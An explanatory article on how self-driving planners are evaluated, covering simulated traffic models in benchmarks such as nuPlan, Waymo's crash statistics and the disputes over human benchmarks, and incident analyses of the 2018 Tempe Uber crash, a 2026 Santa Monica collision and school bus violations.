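*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes how nuPlan's usual reactive traffic works. Each simulated driver follows the centre of a lane and sets their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same rule as the old planner. In its standard form, the rule is

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

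Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ their desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ how fast they are closing on it. The desired gap $s^*$ depends on a minimum distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$, a maximum acceleration $a$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$.

Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 10 metres per second, would like to do 15, and can accelerate at up to 1.5 metres per second squared. The driver's desired gap is a minimum distance of 2 metres plus a time gap of 1.5 seconds, which comes to 17 metres at this speed. If a car cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, the driver brakes at 5.6 metres per second squared. A moment earlier, with that car still in the next lane and the road ahead empty, the driver would have accelerated at 1.2 metres per second squared. These drivers respond to a car only after it has moved into their lane, so they never make room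 for one that is about to.

The way other drivers behave in a simulation can reverse the ranking of two planners. Suppose a bold planner takes any gap, while a patient one waits until a driver slows. In 100 attempts among drivers who always brake for a car in front, the bold planner would merge every time and the patient one perhaps 80 times. If ten of those drivers wouldn't brake in time, the bold planner would have ten collisions and the patient one might have none.

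*Towards learning-based planning* warned that traffic built on IDM could give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those drivers with a network that had learned from recorded traffic, so they could also steer around a conflict. On the hardest scenes, the order reversed:

| Planner | Score with IDM traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
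| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed stayed ahead on ordinary scenes, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. In the hard scenes with learned traffic, much of the difference was in the progress score, which was 64.7 for Diffusion Planner and 46.7 for PDM-Closed.

The new traffic may be biased too. Its drivers come from a diffusion model, the same kind of network as Diffusion Planner, so a learned planner may benefit from familiar behaviour as the rule-based planner did with the old traffic. A ranking that holds with both kinds of traffic would be safer to trust.

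### What current benchmarks test

Recent scores also come from quite different tests. Among the 2026 results covered earlier, Vec-QMDP was tested in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, RiSE-Drive on HUGSIM and DriveMind on Bench2Drive. RiSE-Drive also scored within a point of the human driver on NAVSIM-v1, but other road users didn't react to its driving in that test, so the score is weak evidence about merging or yielding.

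Two other benchmarks address gaps in these tests. interPlan edits nuPlan scenes to add unusual problems, such as a crash site or a jaywalking pedestrian. Waymo's simulated-agents challenge scores the simulated people instead of the planner. Entrants generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a scene, and they score well if people's recorded behavior looks plausible among those versions. A model could do well on that test and still simulate the wrong reactions to a self-driving car, because the recordings don't show how people respond to a planner that pushes into smaller gaps than the recorded drivers did.

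Some researchers use simulated traffic to estimate crash rates. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes with the planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Faulty sensing can't explain the crashes, because the planner was given perfect information about its surroundings. But the human rate comes from real traffic, and the simulated drivers may create more dangerous situations than real ones do. Testing a model of a careful human driver in the same simulation would show how much of the gap comes from the planner.

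### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most driverless miles with published crash figures. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

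The crash types are more informative. The intervals below are calculated from Waymo's counts alone and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from humans | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
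| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. It also reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%), 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 82% fewer cyclist injury crashes, so the reductions have persisted as the fleet has grown.

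In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, published an independent analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 such Waymo crashes. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human drivers:

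| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall reduction is well supported, but with only three cyclist crashes, the cyclist crash rate could be anywhere from well under half the human rate to more than triple it. This is consistent with Waymo's 86% figure, which covers over five times as many miles and counts injuries, whereas Teoh and colleagues counted crashes serious enough for a police report.

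Other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars an estimated 40% less often than they rear-end human-driven cars, although the interval just includes no difference. This is also some evidence against the worry that cautious cars cause crashes by braking for no good reason, because if Waymo's cars often did that, other drivers should rear-end them more often.

### Arguments over the human benchmark

The apparent reduction in injury crashes depends on which human crash rate is used as the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles by the company's count and 0.31 by Teoh and colleagues' count, so the reduction is 90% using Waymo's figures and 76% using theirs. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the lower benchmark would give 47%, but that would mix two definitions of an injury crash.

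Part of the gap comes from underreporting. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to the police, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense streets have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used rates for the whole urbanized area, including suburbs. Waymo's approach gives a fairer comparison if the weighting is right, but its result depends more on a model.

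Critics also ask which human drivers Waymo's cars should be compared with. Suppose drunk and distracted drivers account for 10% of miles and 40% of crashes. The remaining drivers would crash at two-thirds of the average rate, so an 82% reduction compared with the average would be a 73% reduction compared with them. Waymo says it can't calculate this properly because nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired.

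*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo is harder to compare with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared it with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but only about a million driverless Waymo miles were available at the time.

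Injury figures for robotaxis are hard to interpret because a car between trips has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from every operator of automated driving systems (ADS). Among driverless crashes serious enough to compare, 28% injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. When only occupied cars were counted, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that its cars crash less, but empty cars still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

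Jang's method needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them from behind. Counting every tow as a sign of severity would make automated cars look worse than they are, since operators may tow a car simply because it can't resume driving itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did.

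### Why fatal crashes need more miles

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 instances of human drivers being involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 over the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes on average. If Waymo's true rate were half that, it would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference. Even an 80% reduction in fatal crashes would take about 400 million miles to show reliably. Injury crashes are far more common, so about 7 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate.

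Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough to show whether it has fewer of them. It includes them among serious-injury crashes, for which it has driven far enough to show a reduction. That reduction makes fewer deaths likely, but serious and fatal crashes may have different causes.

### Tempe, 2018

Crash rates don't explain why a car hit someone. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

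The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, it was then some 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 32 metres by braking at 6 metres per second squared. But the software repeatedly reclassified her, alternating between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions.

Those positions were the evidence that she was crossing. Someone walking across a road at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres sideways in two seconds, which is easy to see in a series of measurements. After a reset, the software had only one position, from which it could not calculate her speed. A filter like those that track lane changes would have kept the evidence from her earlier positions and treated her class as another uncertain quantity.

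The software also had no way to represent a pedestrian's intention to cross outside a crosswalk, so it might have predicted the wrong path even with a better tracker.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was coming. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph, whereas braking at once could have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

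The NTSB identified the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. The car needed her to intervene because of its forecasting errors.

### Santa Monica, 2026

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that month that the child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

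If those numbers are right, the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy. But the comparison starts the human driver at 17 mph as well. A careful driver passing double-parked cars at school drop-off might have been going slower. Speed lost in braking depends on squares, so a car that goes from 17 mph to 6 in a given distance would have stopped in the same distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

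with equally hard braking. A difference of 1 mph could therefore have avoided contact, if the child's movement and the car's response were otherwise the same.

The car couldn't infer the intention of someone it couldn't see, so this was a different failure from the one in Tempe. Planners that account for blind spots try to keep the car slow enough to allow for a hidden child, and the question is whether this car was. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened inquiries, but November coverage in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gave no findings from either.

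### School buses

It is illegal for a car to pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, even if the car can predict perfectly that nobody will cross. A planner that weighs probabilities could still decide to pass if it treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle and saw a clear road.

The incidents on record suggest that failing to see the bus was only part of the problem. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars could slow or stop and then drive past the bus. In Austin, where the school district documented 19 violations, one car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. That car may have both broken the rule and misjudged the student, but if it had followed the rule, it would have stayed stopped without needing to judge what she would do.

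Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny notes that the inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential.

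Most of the school bus violations came after the fix, but that doesn't establish that the cars got worse. Waymo drove about 170.7 million driverless miles up to the end of 2025 and another 100 million in the first half of 2026, so a steady rate would also have produced many later violations. If the fix had worked fully, though, there should have been hardly any. Comparing violations per school bus encountered before and after the fix would settle whether the cars got worse.

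This kind of failure appears in crash rates only if the car hits someone, so a fleet can have 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and still repeatedly break a rule meant to protect children.

### Which planner earned the result?

Waymo's record measures a whole service: sensors, software, maps, remote assistance and the choice of where to drive. The totals also combine miles from every software version. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each one.

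Single-vehicle crashes fell by 97%, but avoiding those mostly takes attention and sensible speed, not a forecast of anyone's intentions. The large reduction at intersections may owe more to prediction, since drivers there have to work out who will yield. But even a car with a fairly crude planner would avoid many of those crashes if it never ran a red light and watched every direction at once.

To separate these effects, a company could randomly assign two planners to otherwise identical cars in the same city. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each planner would need about 530 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in injury crash rates. The combined distance is nearly four times what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026. Hard braking and near misses are common enough to compare much sooner, but researchers would first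 have to show that they predict injuries.
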